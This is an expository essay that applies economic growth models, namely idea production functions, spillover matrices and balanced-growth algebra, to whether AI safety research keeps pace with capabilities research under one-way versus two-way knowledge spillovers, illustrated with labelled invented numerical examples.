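# Does safety research keep pace with AI capabilities through one-way knowledge spillovers, or is two-way transfer needed?

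## Research spillovers and three meanings of keeping pace

A knowledge spillover occurs when one field's results make research in another field more productive. Most economic theories of long-run growth depend on some kind of spillover, and economists have begun to apply these theories to research on artificial intelligence (AI).

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). Safety researchers clearly borrow from capabilities research, but it is much less clear whether borrowing is enough for safety research to keep pace, or whether capabilities research must also draw on safety research.

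Whether safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities is a question about growth, which economists model with equations. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which work in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It derives the condition under which growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

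### Why ideas spill over

Economists call ideas nonrival because anyone can use them without using them up. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

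In Romer's example, a hard disk maker spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers produces 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second, identical factory doubles the output to 4 trillion megabytes without needing a second design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive for it, the two factories would produce 6 trillion megabytes, so doubling all the inputs would triple the output.

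A nonrival idea can still have an owner. The holder of a patent on a widget can stop other people from making widgets, but not from reading the patent application and learning something that helps them design what Romer calls a wodget. That lesson is the spillover, and secrecy can block it, at least for a while. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

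Unlike knowledge, researchers and computer chips are rival. An hour of computing used for capabilities research can't also be used for safety research. So the two fields can share their findings while still competing for the people and chips needed to produce new ones.

### The idea production function

Romer expressed this as an equation for research output, which economists call an idea production function. The number of new designs per year equals a constant times research effort times the stock of existing designs. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago, but gets more done because she can use the solutions found since then.

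Dividing both sides by the stock of knowledge shows that its growth rate depends only on research effort, so a team of constant size produces constant percentage growth forever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

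The trouble is that research effort has not stayed constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that equations like Romer's do not fit the record of industrialised economies. Research effort there had grown enormously, so growth should have sped up enormously too, and it had not. Jones proposed a modified equation, in which ideas can get harder to find. Applied to capabilities research, and in its simplest form, it is:

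g_C = θ × R_C / C^(β_C)

C is the stock of capability knowledge and g_C is the rate at which it grows. R_C is the research input, meaning the people and computing power at work in the field. The exponent β_C measures diminishing returns to ideas: the higher it is, the more research each further proportional gain in knowledge takes. θ is a constant that depends on the units, and economists often choose units that make it 1. Read aloud, the equation is: knowledge grows faster the more research goes in, and more slowly, for the same research, the more people have already found. (The 2021 version also puts an exponent on research input, because two teams may make the same discovery. An exponent of 1 gives the equation above.)

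Suppose 100 researchers start with 100 known ideas and find 10 new ones in a year, so the stock of ideas grows by 10%. Once the stock reaches 200, the number of new ideas the same researchers find each year depends on β_C.

| β_C | New ideas in a year | Growth rate | Researchers needed to get back to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7% | 141 |
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 200 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5% | 400 |

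The top row is Romer's case. The growth rate falls in every row where β_C is above zero, but the number of new ideas falls below the original 10 only when β_C is above 1. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes researchers as standing on the shoulders of earlier ones when β_C is below 1, so each finds more than before. When β_C is above 1, they are fishing in a pond where the easy fish have already been caught.

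β is above zero for the density of transistors on a chip, the most commonly cited example. Jones reports that after roughly fifty years of steady doubling, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s.

When β_C is above zero, the growth rate of knowledge falls over time if the research team stays the same size, so steady growth needs a growing team. For the right-hand side of the equation to stay constant, R_C has to grow β_C times as fast as C. On a path of balanced growth, where every stock grows at a constant rate, this gives g_C = r_C / β_C, where r_C is the growth rate of research input. If β_C is 2 and research input grows by 20% a year, knowledge grows by 10% a year. Doubling the staff once speeds up discovery for a while and leaves the field permanently further ahead, but it does not raise the long-run growth rate. In Romer's model a larger research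 effort permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in the 1995 paper's modified version the long-run rate depends on things, such as population growth, that economists usually take as given.

Safety research would have the same equation, with S in place of C, if it stood alone. It does not.

### Two fields and the arrows between them

A safety researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon can have an AI coding assistant write and run the tests in an afternoon. Capabilities researchers made the assistant good at programming, so its help is an inflow, a spillover from capabilities research into safety research. The forum writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, describes such help as the main alignment strategy of the AI labs. It suits tasks with a score that anyone can check, such as how well a model resists attempts to trick it into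 breaking its rules. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Capabilities research also provides a more basic inflow, the models that safety researchers study.

Knowledge also flows from safety research into capabilities research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is used in popular chatbots. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research but acknowledges that it also generates economic value and that people in the field dispute the label.

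The dispute is hard to settle because many papers belong to both fields. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), for example, splits truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being confident only when right) and honesty. Better accuracy is better capability, while honesty is much more clearly a matter of safety, so a paper that raises "truthfulness" may improve capability, safety or both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gains in general ability "capabilities externalities", and they want researchers to measure them alongside the safety gains and improve the ratio between the two. The Center for AI Safety states in *Research Projects* that it does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general.

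These rules are sensible for choosing projects but would be poor definitions for measuring spillovers. Anyone who counts only work that leaves general capabilities unchanged as safety research will find almost no return flow, because the definition excludes it. Defining the fields by the work's intended purpose avoids this problem. RLHF developed to make models behave then counts as safety research regardless of its other uses, and the size of the return flow remains an empirical question.

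A diagram of these spillovers has two circles, C for capability knowledge and S for safety knowledge. An arrow from C to S represents the inflow, with strength φ_S, and an arrow from S to C represents the return flow, with strength φ_C. The spillover is one-way if only the arrow from C to S is present, and two-way if both are, in which case the arrows form a loop.

Each circle may also have an arrow that leaves it and curves back to it. This arrow represents a self-spillover, in which a field's past results make its later research more productive. In the idea production function, a self-spillover is present whenever β is below 1, because each researcher then finds more new ideas as the stock of ideas grows. In *Economic development and the structure of cross-technology interactions*, Bondarev and Krysiak (2020) prove for one family of growth models that exponential growth requires either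 a self-spillover or a loop somewhere in the diagram.

### What "keeping pace" can mean

Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that researchers think the leading companies are too focused on racing for capability while safety falls behind. FAR.AI (2026), a safety research organisation, similarly argues in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, an account of its own conference, that capability will keep advancing by itself and that reliability is neglected. Neither source defines what would count as safety having caught up, which could mean at least three things.

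(a) Continued growth means that g_S, the growth rate of safety knowledge, stays positive and does not approach zero.

(b) Matched growth means that safety knowledge grows at least as fast as capability knowledge, so the pace ratio g_S / g_C is 1 or more.

(c) Sufficiency. There is enough safety knowledge for the capability that AI systems have reached, so that risk does not rise.

In (a), as in growth theory, a field fades when its growth rate falls toward zero. A field that adds ten results every year never stops growing, but its growth rate drops from 10% when it has 100 results to 1% when it has 1,000.

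Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee meeting the others. In the three invented cases below, capability knowledge doubles every year, but the cases differ in how fast safety knowledge grows and how much of it the new capabilities require.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability knowledge in every case | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Steady but slow: safety knowledge | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 |
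| Steady but slow: amount needed | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| Level but short: safety knowledge | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Level but short: amount needed | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Stalled but enough: safety knowledge | 100 | 120 | 125 | 125 |
| Stalled but enough: amount needed | 100 | 110 | 115 | 115 |

In the steady-but-slow case, safety research grows by 10% a year indefinitely, but it neither matches the growth of capabilities research nor produces enough safety knowledge. In the level-but-short case, safety research matches capabilities research exactly, but the danger still grows because each doubling of capability triples the amount of safety knowledge needed. In the stalled-but-enough case, safety research has stopped and the pace ratio has dropped to zero, but nobody is worse off because the later gains in capability brought no new hazards.

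In 2023, Anthropic treated something close to the last case as a real possibility. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient for alignment. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so no amount of safety knowledge would be enough. The scenarios differ in how steeply the amount of safety knowledge needed rises, and we cannot infer that from the growth rate of S.

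There is some reason to expect the amount needed to rise. Anthropic makes a comparison with chess, where a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. At FAR.AI's workshop in July 2026, one complaint was that models had already overtaken the human experts who grade them on some benchmarks. Tests that were good enough for the previous year's models had become inadequate because the models improved, even though researchers knew no less than before. But the amount needed may not rise for every safety problem. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, some safety problems go away as models improve, while others worsen or appear for the first time.

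A further weakness of matched growth is that the result depends on how knowledge is measured. Romer could count designs, but there is no agreed way to count safety or capability knowledge. Suppose an index of safety knowledge rises from 100 to 110 in a year, an increase of 10%. Squaring the index turns the same change into a rise from 10,000 to 12,100, or 21%. If capability knowledge grew by 15%, safety is behind on the first index and ahead on the second. Sufficiency avoids this problem because it compares the safety knowledge people have with the safety knowledge they need, on a single scale. But somebody must work out what they need, which is a worse problem.

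Whether a one-way spillover is enough depends on which of the three meanings of keeping pace is used. For continued growth, it is enough if the inflow, the safety field's self-spillover and its research input together keep g_S from fading. Matched growth also depends on g_C, which a return flow raises, so a two-way spillover could speed up safety research without improving the pace ratio. For sufficiency, the return flow might even do harm if the capabilities it brings forward need more safety knowledge than the loop sends back.

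## The growth theorem on one-way and two-way spillovers

Bondarev and Krysiak's theorem bears most directly on continued growth. In their model, knowledge can keep growing exponentially with two-way spillovers but not with one-way spillovers. This doesn't show that safety research must also feed capabilities research to keep pace with it. The result for one-way spillovers depends on a condition that capabilities research probably fails to meet, and one field can keep up with another whether or not either grows exponentially.

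### The model

Their economy has a fixed number of technologies and a fixed number of researchers. One firm owns each technology, hires researchers to improve it, and charges manufacturers for using it. The quality of technology i, written q_i, corresponds to a knowledge stock such as C or S. It rises at the rate

dq_i/dt = R_i^ν × (f_i1 q_1 + f_i2 q_2 + … + f_iN q_N + α)

R_i is the number of researchers working on technology i. The exponent ν lies between 0 and 1, so doubling a team less than doubles its output. If ν is 1/2, a firm has to quadruple its team to double the output. The bracket measures how productive the researchers are. In it, α is their productivity without any earlier knowledge to draw on, and each f_ij measures how much the quality of technology j helps research on technology i.

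The f's form a grid, the spillover matrix F, with a row for each receiver and a column for each giver. For capabilities and safety research it has four entries:

| | From C | From S |
|---|---|---|
| To C | f_CC, self-spillover of capabilities research | f_CS, return flow |
| To S | f_SC, inflow | f_SS, self-spillover of safety research |

f_SC corresponds to φ_S, and f_CS corresponds to φ_C. The self-spillovers are on the main diagonal.

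The bracket is a plain sum, so if every quality doubles, researchers become about twice as productive, however much people have already found. Romer made the same assumption. Diminishing returns to ideas would change the results considerably.

All the firms hire from one pool of researchers at one wage. A firm keeps hiring until another researcher would add less than the wage, so firms with more productive researchers hire more of them. The ratio of two firms' team sizes is the ratio of their brackets raised to the power 1/(1 − ν). If ν is 1/2, that power is 2, so a firm whose researchers are twice as productive hires four times as many. When hiring, a firm takes account of the spillovers it receives but ignores those it gives, because nobody pays it for them.

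Lemma 1 of the paper describes the effect of this hiring when at least one technology grows without limit and some research draws on it. Technologies that draw on the fastest-growing one, directly or through a chain of others, keep a steady share of the researchers and all grow at the same rate in the long run. The share working on the other technologies shrinks towards zero because rival firms can make ever better use of the same people, even though these researchers are no worse than before.

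The starting levels of knowledge can also matter. Suppose capabilities research had a self-spillover of 1 and safety research one of 0.5, with no spillover between them and ν at 1/2. In the model, all researchers would eventually work on capabilities, unless safety knowledge started at more than four times the size of capability knowledge, in which case they would all eventually work on safety.

### Chains and loops

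Proposition 2 gives the long-run growth that each kind of spillover structure produces.

| Spillover structure | Long-run growth according to Proposition 2 |
|---|---|
| No spillovers | Linear, so the growth rate falls towards zero |
| Self-spillovers only | Exponential for the technology with the strongest self-spillover, while the others stagnate |
| One-way spillovers, no self-spillovers | Linear |
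| At least one two-way pair, no self-spillovers | Exponential for at least some technologies |
| Every technology linked to every other, directly or through a chain | Exponential for all |

(The second row assumes that no weaker technology has a large head start, as in the example above.)

To see why loops make such a difference, we can hold the team sizes fixed and suppose that all the qualities grow at the same constant rate λ. Once the qualities are large, α is too small to matter. If the units are chosen so that R_i^ν equals 1 for every team, applying F to the qualities must multiply each of them by λ. Such a λ is an eigenvalue of F, and a positive one means that exponential growth is possible.

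If spillovers run only one way and no technology draws on itself, we can number the technologies so that each draws only on those before it. F is then lower triangular with zeros on its diagonal. Technology 1 receives no spillovers, so λq_1 must be zero. If λ is not zero, q_1 must be zero. Technology 2 draws only on technology 1, so q_2 must also be zero, and the same holds for every later technology. A nonzero λ therefore leaves no set of qualities that could grow at a constant rate, so the only possible eigenvalue is zero.

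Jain and Krishna, in *Emergence and Growth of Complex Networks in Adaptive Systems*, prove the same thing by counting routes. They study networks of molecules in which some speed up the production of others, and every link has a strength of either 1 or 0. The nth power of the matrix of links counts the n-step routes between molecules. If the network has no loops, every route ends, so a high enough power contains only zeros and all the eigenvalues must be zero. If it has a loop, a route can continue forever, so the powers never vanish and the largest eigenvalue is at least 1.

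For a two-way pair of technologies, the constant-growth condition consists of two equations:

λ q_i = f_ij q_j

λ q_j = f_ji q_i

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling the qualities gives λ² = f_ij f_ji, so λ = √(f_ij f_ji). Growth is therefore exponential whenever both spillovers are positive, however weak, but the growth rate is zero if either spillover is zero, however strong the other is. For example, an inflow of 0.5 with a return flow of 0.02 gives λ = √0.01 = 0.1, or growth of 10% a year.

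This is why Bondarev and Krysiak emphasise that their result depends on the structure of the spillovers, not their size. But size matters a great deal over any period that people plan for. In the same example, a return flow of 0.0002 still produces exponential growth, but at 1% a year, so knowledge takes about 70 years to double. Over a decade, such a field would be hard to tell from one with no return flow.

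Bondarev and Krysiak illustrate the theorem with four technologies. A 1 in the grid below marks a spillover, and they change only the top right entry.

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 1 |
| To 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, technology 1 gives to all the others and receives nothing, while technology 4 receives and gives nothing. Every arrow runs forwards in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, so there is no loop. Some of the technologies grow faster than linearly for a while, but Bondarev and Krysiak report that competition for researchers brings growth back to linear in the long run. Then they add a link from technology 4 to technology 1. It closes three loops at once, the shortest of which runs from 1 to 4 and straight back. The largest eigenvalue jumps from zero to about 1.47, and growth becomes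 exponential. (Their description of the first grid has givers and receivers the other way round from their equation, which makes no difference to the eigenvalues.)

Patent records show a pattern that fits the theorem. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) sorts patents into 121 classes and draws an arrow from one class to another when patenting in the first preceded patenting in the second, in the same region, more often than chance would explain. In 1980, classes that belonged to a loop of arrows, or received an arrow from a loop, averaged about twice as many patents as the other classes, and by 2011 about ten times as many. This doesn't prove that the loops caused the growth, because the arrows record only the order, and one field's patents can precede another's when both respond to the same demand.

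### The condition on self-spillovers

Bondarev and Krysiak's Proposition 2 rules out exponential growth from one-way spillovers only if every entry on the diagonal of F is zero, meaning that no technology has a self-spillover. For AI, this condition is the most important part of the theorem. The abstract doesn't mention self-spillovers and gives one-way interactions as an example of a structure that cannot produce exponential growth.

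A self-spillover is the shortest possible loop. In *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks*, Jain and Krishna count a node with a link to itself as a one-member cycle. When knowledge flows between the two fields only from C to S, the matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, f_CC and f_SS. If f_CC is positive, capability knowledge grows exponentially by itself, and the inflow passes that growth on to safety without any return flow from S to C.

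Capabilities research very likely has some self-spillover, since its researchers build on earlier training methods and use earlier models in their work. The strength of this self-spillover is an open question, but the theorem's negative result holds only if it is exactly zero.

The diagonal entries can also be negative. *Dynamic heterogeneous R&D with cross-technologies interactions* (Bondarev and Krysiak, 2017), an earlier working paper without the competition for researchers, assumes that a technology's quality decays unless its firm keeps working on it, which makes these entries negative. If every technology decays and spillovers are one-way, quality settles at a fixed level instead of growing linearly. Lasting growth in this version requires a loop whose spillovers are strong enough to overcome the decay.

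### Two fields and one arrow

Bondarev and Krysiak do not apply their model to AI. The calculations below use their equations with invented numbers, and the results are not theirs. Suppose capabilities research has a self-spillover of f_CC = 1, and safety research receives an inflow from it of f_SC = 0.5. Safety research has no self-spillover (f_SS = 0), and there is no spillover from safety to capabilities (f_CS = 0). The calculations set ν = 1/2, leave out α, and use units in which capability knowledge would grow by 10% a year if every researcher worked on capabilities.

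For a given C, a safety researcher is half as productive as a capabilities researcher because the brackets are 0.5C and C. Squaring this ratio gives one safety researcher for every four in capabilities, so a fifth of all researchers work on safety. That share stays constant because C cancels out of the ratio.

With 80% of the researchers, capability knowledge grows by 10% × √0.8, or 8.9% a year. Safety research adds 0.1 × √0.2 × 0.5C, or about 0.022C, a year. For S to grow by 8.9% a year as well, that addition must be 8.9% of S, which makes S a quarter of C. If safety knowledge begins at zero, it approaches that level as follows:

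| Year | C | S | S as a share of C | Growth rate of S | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 10 | 245 | 36 | 15% | 15.1% | 1.69 |
| 20 | 598 | 125 | 21% | 10.7% | 1.20 |
| 40 | 3,579 | 870 | 24% | 9.2% | 1.03 |

A one-way spillover is therefore enough for continued growth and for matched growth. It is enough for sufficiency only if a quarter as much safety knowledge as capability knowledge, on these invented scales, would keep risk from rising. The model doesn't determine whether it would.

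The starting point strongly affects the early years. If safety and capability knowledge both begin at 100, safety knowledge grows only 2.2% a year at first, so the pace ratio starts at 0.25 and climbs slowly towards 1. A researcher who measured the ratio over a few years could get almost any value, although the long-run value is the same in both cases.

Changing the strength of the inflow doesn't change the long-run pace ratio either. With these settings, S settles at f_SC squared times C. If the inflow is 0.1 instead of 0.5, safety research ends up with about 1% of the researchers and safety knowledge settles at 1% of capability knowledge, but the two still grow at the same rate. They also grow at the same rate if the split of researchers is fixed by decree. With half of the researchers on safety, S settles at half of C, and both grow by 7.1% a year.

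Adding a weak return flow, f_CS = 0.1, raises growth in both fields from 8.9% to 9.2% a year, and the pace ratio still settles at 1. But the ratio of safety knowledge to capability knowledge falls from 25% to about 24%, because the return flow makes capabilities researchers more productive and firms move some people from safety research to capabilities research. Even so, the total amount of safety knowledge in this example is eventually higher than it would be with a one-way spillover.

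### Exponential growth and keeping up are different questions

The next example removes the self-spillover of capabilities research, so the negative half of the theorem applies. The inflow stays at 0.5, and the two teams have fixed sizes instead of firms bidding for researchers. Each team adds one unit of knowledge a year on its own, and both stocks start at zero.

Capability knowledge then grows linearly, so C = t after t years. Safety researchers also add one unit a year unaided, but the inflow adds another 0.5C a year. Their stock is therefore S = t + t²/4, which grows quadratically.

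| Year | C | S | Growth rate of C | Growth rate of S | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 10% | 17.1% | 1.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,600 | 1% | 1.96% | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 251,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.00 |

Neither field grows exponentially, and both growth rates fall towards zero, so safety research fails the test of continued growth. It passes the test of matched growth, however, because its pace ratio approaches 2. Jain and Krishna find the same pattern in chains of molecules without loops. The amount of each molecule grows as a power of time, and that power rises by one with each step from the source, so each molecule outgrows the one before it.

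With fixed teams and no diminishing returns, any inflow from capability research, however weak, ensures that safety knowledge eventually grows at least as fast as capability knowledge. If capability knowledge grows exponentially, the inflow grows at the same rate, and a strong self-spillover in safety research can only make safety knowledge grow faster. The theorem on one-way spillovers establishes whether the whole system can grow exponentially, but it doesn't imply that the receiving field falls behind.

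When firms compete for researchers, the result shifts further towards safety. Each year the inflow makes safety researchers more productive, while the productivity of capabilities researchers, who now receive no spillovers, stays the same. So firms move more and more people into safety. Bondarev and Krysiak argue in their appendix that in such cases the technologies that give spillovers stop growing, so the spillover to the receiving technology stops rising and that technology grows linearly.

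That isn't quite right for two fields. Capability knowledge can't stop growing, because if it levelled off, its share of researchers would level off too, and those researchers would make it grow again. Solving the equations with ν at 1/2 shows that C eventually grows in proportion to the square root of time and S in proportion to time to the power 1.5. S therefore grows faster than linearly, but both growth rates still fall towards zero, so the claim of no exponential growth still holds. The pace ratio approaches 3.

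### When the receiving field takes all the researchers

Proposition 3 concerns two groups of technologies, each with its own loops, and a one-way spillover from the first group to the second. Bondarev and Krysiak show that, for suitable spillovers and starting levels, the first group has most of the researchers at first, but only the second group develops in the long run. They call this a technology transition. Their main example is energy, where the world moved from biomass to coal, then to oil, and has begun to move to renewables.

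The two-field example produces such a transition if safety research also has a self-spillover, say f_SS = 0.6. This is weaker than the self-spillover of capabilities research, which is still 1, and the inflow is still 0.5. When there is hardly any safety knowledge, a fifth of the researchers work on safety, as before, but each gain in safety knowledge now makes safety researchers more productive, which draws in more of them. Their share passes one half when S reaches five-sixths of C and keeps rising towards 100%, and capability knowledge almost stops growing.

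Firms do this badly. Growth in total knowledge falls from about 11% a year at the start to 6% at the end, because the researchers have left the field with the stronger self-spillover. Bondarev and Krysiak say in a footnote that these transitions always raise growth, but this one lowers it. They explain the cause elsewhere in the paper: firms ignore the spillovers they give, so the market for researchers rewards fields that receive them.

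Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, find that a planner who cared about long-run growth would put the most researchers in fields whose knowledge helps many others. They estimate from patent data that moving American research to the best allocation would be worth the same as a permanent 8% rise in consumption. Their proofs assume that knowledge from every field eventually reaches every other. Their formula can be extended to two fields where knowledge flows only one way and the receiving field depends at least partly on the other. A planner interested only in long-run growth would then have no reason to put anyone in the receiving field. If safety is that field, it would get researchers only because people value safety for its own sake.

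In the model, AI companies can abandon capabilities research because safety researchers have become so productive, an outcome that is hard to imagine. This is possible because Bondarev and Krysiak set the demand for goods so that one more unit of quality earns the same extra profit in every technology, at every level of quality. Firms then differ only in the spillovers they give and receive, so spillovers determine where everyone works. The assumption also makes the model solvable. They argue that most of their long-run results would hold if extra quality paid somewhat more in technologies that lag behind, but even then no technology is inherently less profitable than another.

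Safety may well be less profitable than capability, because a company can charge more for a more capable model, while part of the benefit of a safer one goes to people who never pay for it. If a unit of safety knowledge earns half as much as a unit of capability knowledge, and the rest of the last example is unchanged, the transition no longer happens when safety research starts small. Safety research then settles at about 9% of the researchers, and S at about 19% of C. The transition returns only if safety earns more than five-sixths as much as capability. Even without the transition, the long-run pace ratio in this model is still 1, because the inflow keeps growing as fast as capability knowledge.

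## What changes when ideas get harder to find

Bondarev and Krysiak assume that spillovers rise in proportion to knowledge, but few real fields behave this way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort. With diminishing returns, whether safety research keeps pace depends partly on how fast research inputs grow and whether the knowledge flowing in from capabilities research is enough to offset the growing difficulty of safety research.

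### Li's two coincidences

In Jones's 1995 model, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth and not on policy. Several economists later argued that this was because the model had only one kind of research. In their models, some researchers invent new products, such as the laser, while others improve existing products, for instance by adapting the laser for surgery. Policy can then change the long-run growth rate. Li (2000), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, objected that these models leave out most of the knowledge that passes between the two kinds of research. When Li included those spillovers, Jones's result returned, except in a special case that requires two exact coincidences.

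A simpler version of the model, from Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, makes it easier to see where the coincidences come from. Let A_1 and A_2 be the two stocks of knowledge. In the notation used so far, with β for a field's diminishing returns and φ for the strength of the spillover it receives, their growth rates are

g_1 = R_1 × A_2^(φ_1) / A_1^(β_1)

g_2 = R_2 × A_1^(φ_2) / A_2^(β_2)

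Both research teams grow at the same rate as the population, r. For g_1 and g_2 to stay constant, the top and bottom of each fraction must grow equally fast, so

β_1 g_1 = r + φ_1 g_2

β_2 g_2 = r + φ_2 g_1

The two equations normally determine the two growth rates, which therefore depend only on r, the βs and the φs. The share of the workforce in research is not in either equation, so a subsidy that raises this share does not change long-run growth.

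Policy can affect long-run growth only if the second equation repeats the first, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. This requires each kind of knowledge to have exactly the same effect on both growth rates (φ_2 = −β_1 for the first kind and φ_1 = −β_2 for the second). Li shows that k kinds of research require at least k such coincidences. Dividing research more finely therefore makes it less likely that policy can affect long-run growth.

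In Li's model, a φ can be negative because progress of one kind can make the other kind harder, since a new product has to start at the quality that existing products have reached. But capabilities and safety research presumably help each other, if they affect each other at all. If both fields also have diminishing returns, the two coincidences cannot occur, and steady growth depends on growing research inputs.

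The one exception is that growth can stay steady with constant research inputs if β_1 × β_2 exactly equals φ_1 × φ_2. Bondarev and Krysiak assume full proportion, which corresponds to β_1 = φ_1 and β_2 = φ_2 and so guarantees this equality. Their economy can therefore grow exponentially with a fixed number of researchers, but its growth would fade if the spillovers weakened slightly.

### Loops that overcome diminishing returns

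If the φs are larger than this equality requires, growth speeds up. Davidson and colleagues find that with two research sectors, growth becomes explosive when

β_1 × β_2 < φ_1 × φ_2

Their two sectors are software and hardware. Both would count as capabilities research here, so their results do not directly concern safety.

The condition is easier to understand if we follow one gain around the loop. If both βs are 1 and both φs are 0.5, a 1% rise in software knowledge eventually leaves hardware knowledge 0.5% higher than it otherwise would have been. That raises software knowledge by another 0.25%, which raises hardware knowledge by another 0.125%, and so on. The gain shrinks to a quarter on each lap, and software knowledge ends up about 1.33% higher. In general, each lap multiplies the gain by φ_1φ_2 / (β_1β_2). If this number is above 1, every lap adds more than the last, and growth explodes.

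In Bondarev and Krysiak's model, any closed loop was enough for exponential growth. With diminishing returns, a weak loop only amplifies the growth that comes from rising research inputs. A one-way spillover does not amplify growth in the field that gives it. One of its φs is zero, so that field's gains do not feed back to it, and growth cannot become explosive as long as both βs are positive.

Automating research strengthens the loops, because the machines that do the research improve as knowledge grows. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all of software research and 5% of the other sectors makes the model reach infinity within six years.

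Cunningham and colleagues extend this approach to a larger set of loops, which run through data, computing power and economic output. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. Loops can also run between organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with several competing developers and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole industry even when no developer could achieve this alone.

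### The pace ratio for capabilities and safety

The same form of equation can describe capabilities and safety. The algebra from here on extends these economists' models, and the results are not theirs. Let C′ and S′ be the new knowledge that each field produces in a year:

C′ = R_C × C^(1 − β_C) × S^(φ_C)

S′ = R_S × S^(1 − β_S) × C^(φ_S)

Dividing each equation by its own stock gives the growth rates. On a path of balanced growth they must satisfy

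β_C g_C = r_C + φ_C g_S

β_S g_S = r_S + φ_S g_C

These are Li's equations, except that the two research inputs can now grow at different rates. The solution is

g_C = (β_S r_C + φ_C r_S) / (β_C β_S − φ_S φ_C)

g_S = (β_C r_S + φ_S r_C) / (β_C β_S − φ_S φ_C)

The bottom line is the same in both, so it cancels out of the pace ratio:

g_S / g_C = (β_C r_S + φ_S r_C) / (β_S r_C + φ_C r_S)

The formula holds while β_C β_S exceeds φ_S φ_C. Otherwise the loop overcomes diminishing returns, and no balanced path exists.

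In the examples below, both βs are 1. Research input grows by 10% a year in capabilities and by 2% in safety.

| Inflow φ_S | Return flow φ_C | Growth of capability knowledge | Growth of safety knowledge | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 22% | 24% | 1.09 |

In the second row, the inflow contributes five of the seven percentage points of growth in safety knowledge, but safety research still falls behind. In the fourth row, safety research outpaces capabilities research without any return flow, even though its own input grows only a fifth as fast. The strength of the inflow has the largest effect on the long-run pace ratio here, whereas it had no effect in Bondarev and Krysiak's model.

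In both pairs of rows, adding a return flow raises both growth rates and lowers the pace ratio. To see why, we can divide the balanced-growth equation for safety by β_S g_C:

g_S / g_C = φ_S / β_S + r_S / (β_S g_C)

The first term is the part of the ratio that comes from the inflow. When capabilities research speeds up, the inflow speeds up too, so this term stays the same. The second term comes from growth in safety research's own input, which does not speed up. A return flow raises g_C and so shrinks the second term. If r_S is zero, the second term is zero and the return flow leaves the ratio unchanged.

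If φ_S is at least as large as β_S, the first term alone is 1 or more, so safety research matches capabilities research however fast the latter grows. If φ_S is smaller, safety research has to expand to keep up. In the example, with an inflow of 0.5 and no return flow, safety input would have to grow by 5% a year to match capabilities research. Adding a return flow of 0.5 would raise that to 10%, the same rate as the input to capabilities research. If φ_C were larger than β_C while φ_S was smaller than β_S, no rate of expansion would be enough, because the extra safety researchers would speed up capabilities more than safety.

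A single increase in staff raises the level of safety knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. In the one-way example with a ratio of 0.70, doubling the safety team once eventually makes safety knowledge twice what it would otherwise have been. Safety knowledge falls behind capability knowledge by 3% a year in that example, so the doubling offsets about 23 years of falling behind.

These are long-run values, and convergence to them can be slow. With a one-way spillover and β_S at 1, a small gap between the growth rate of safety knowledge and its long-run value shrinks by roughly half each time safety knowledge doubles, which takes about ten years in the example.

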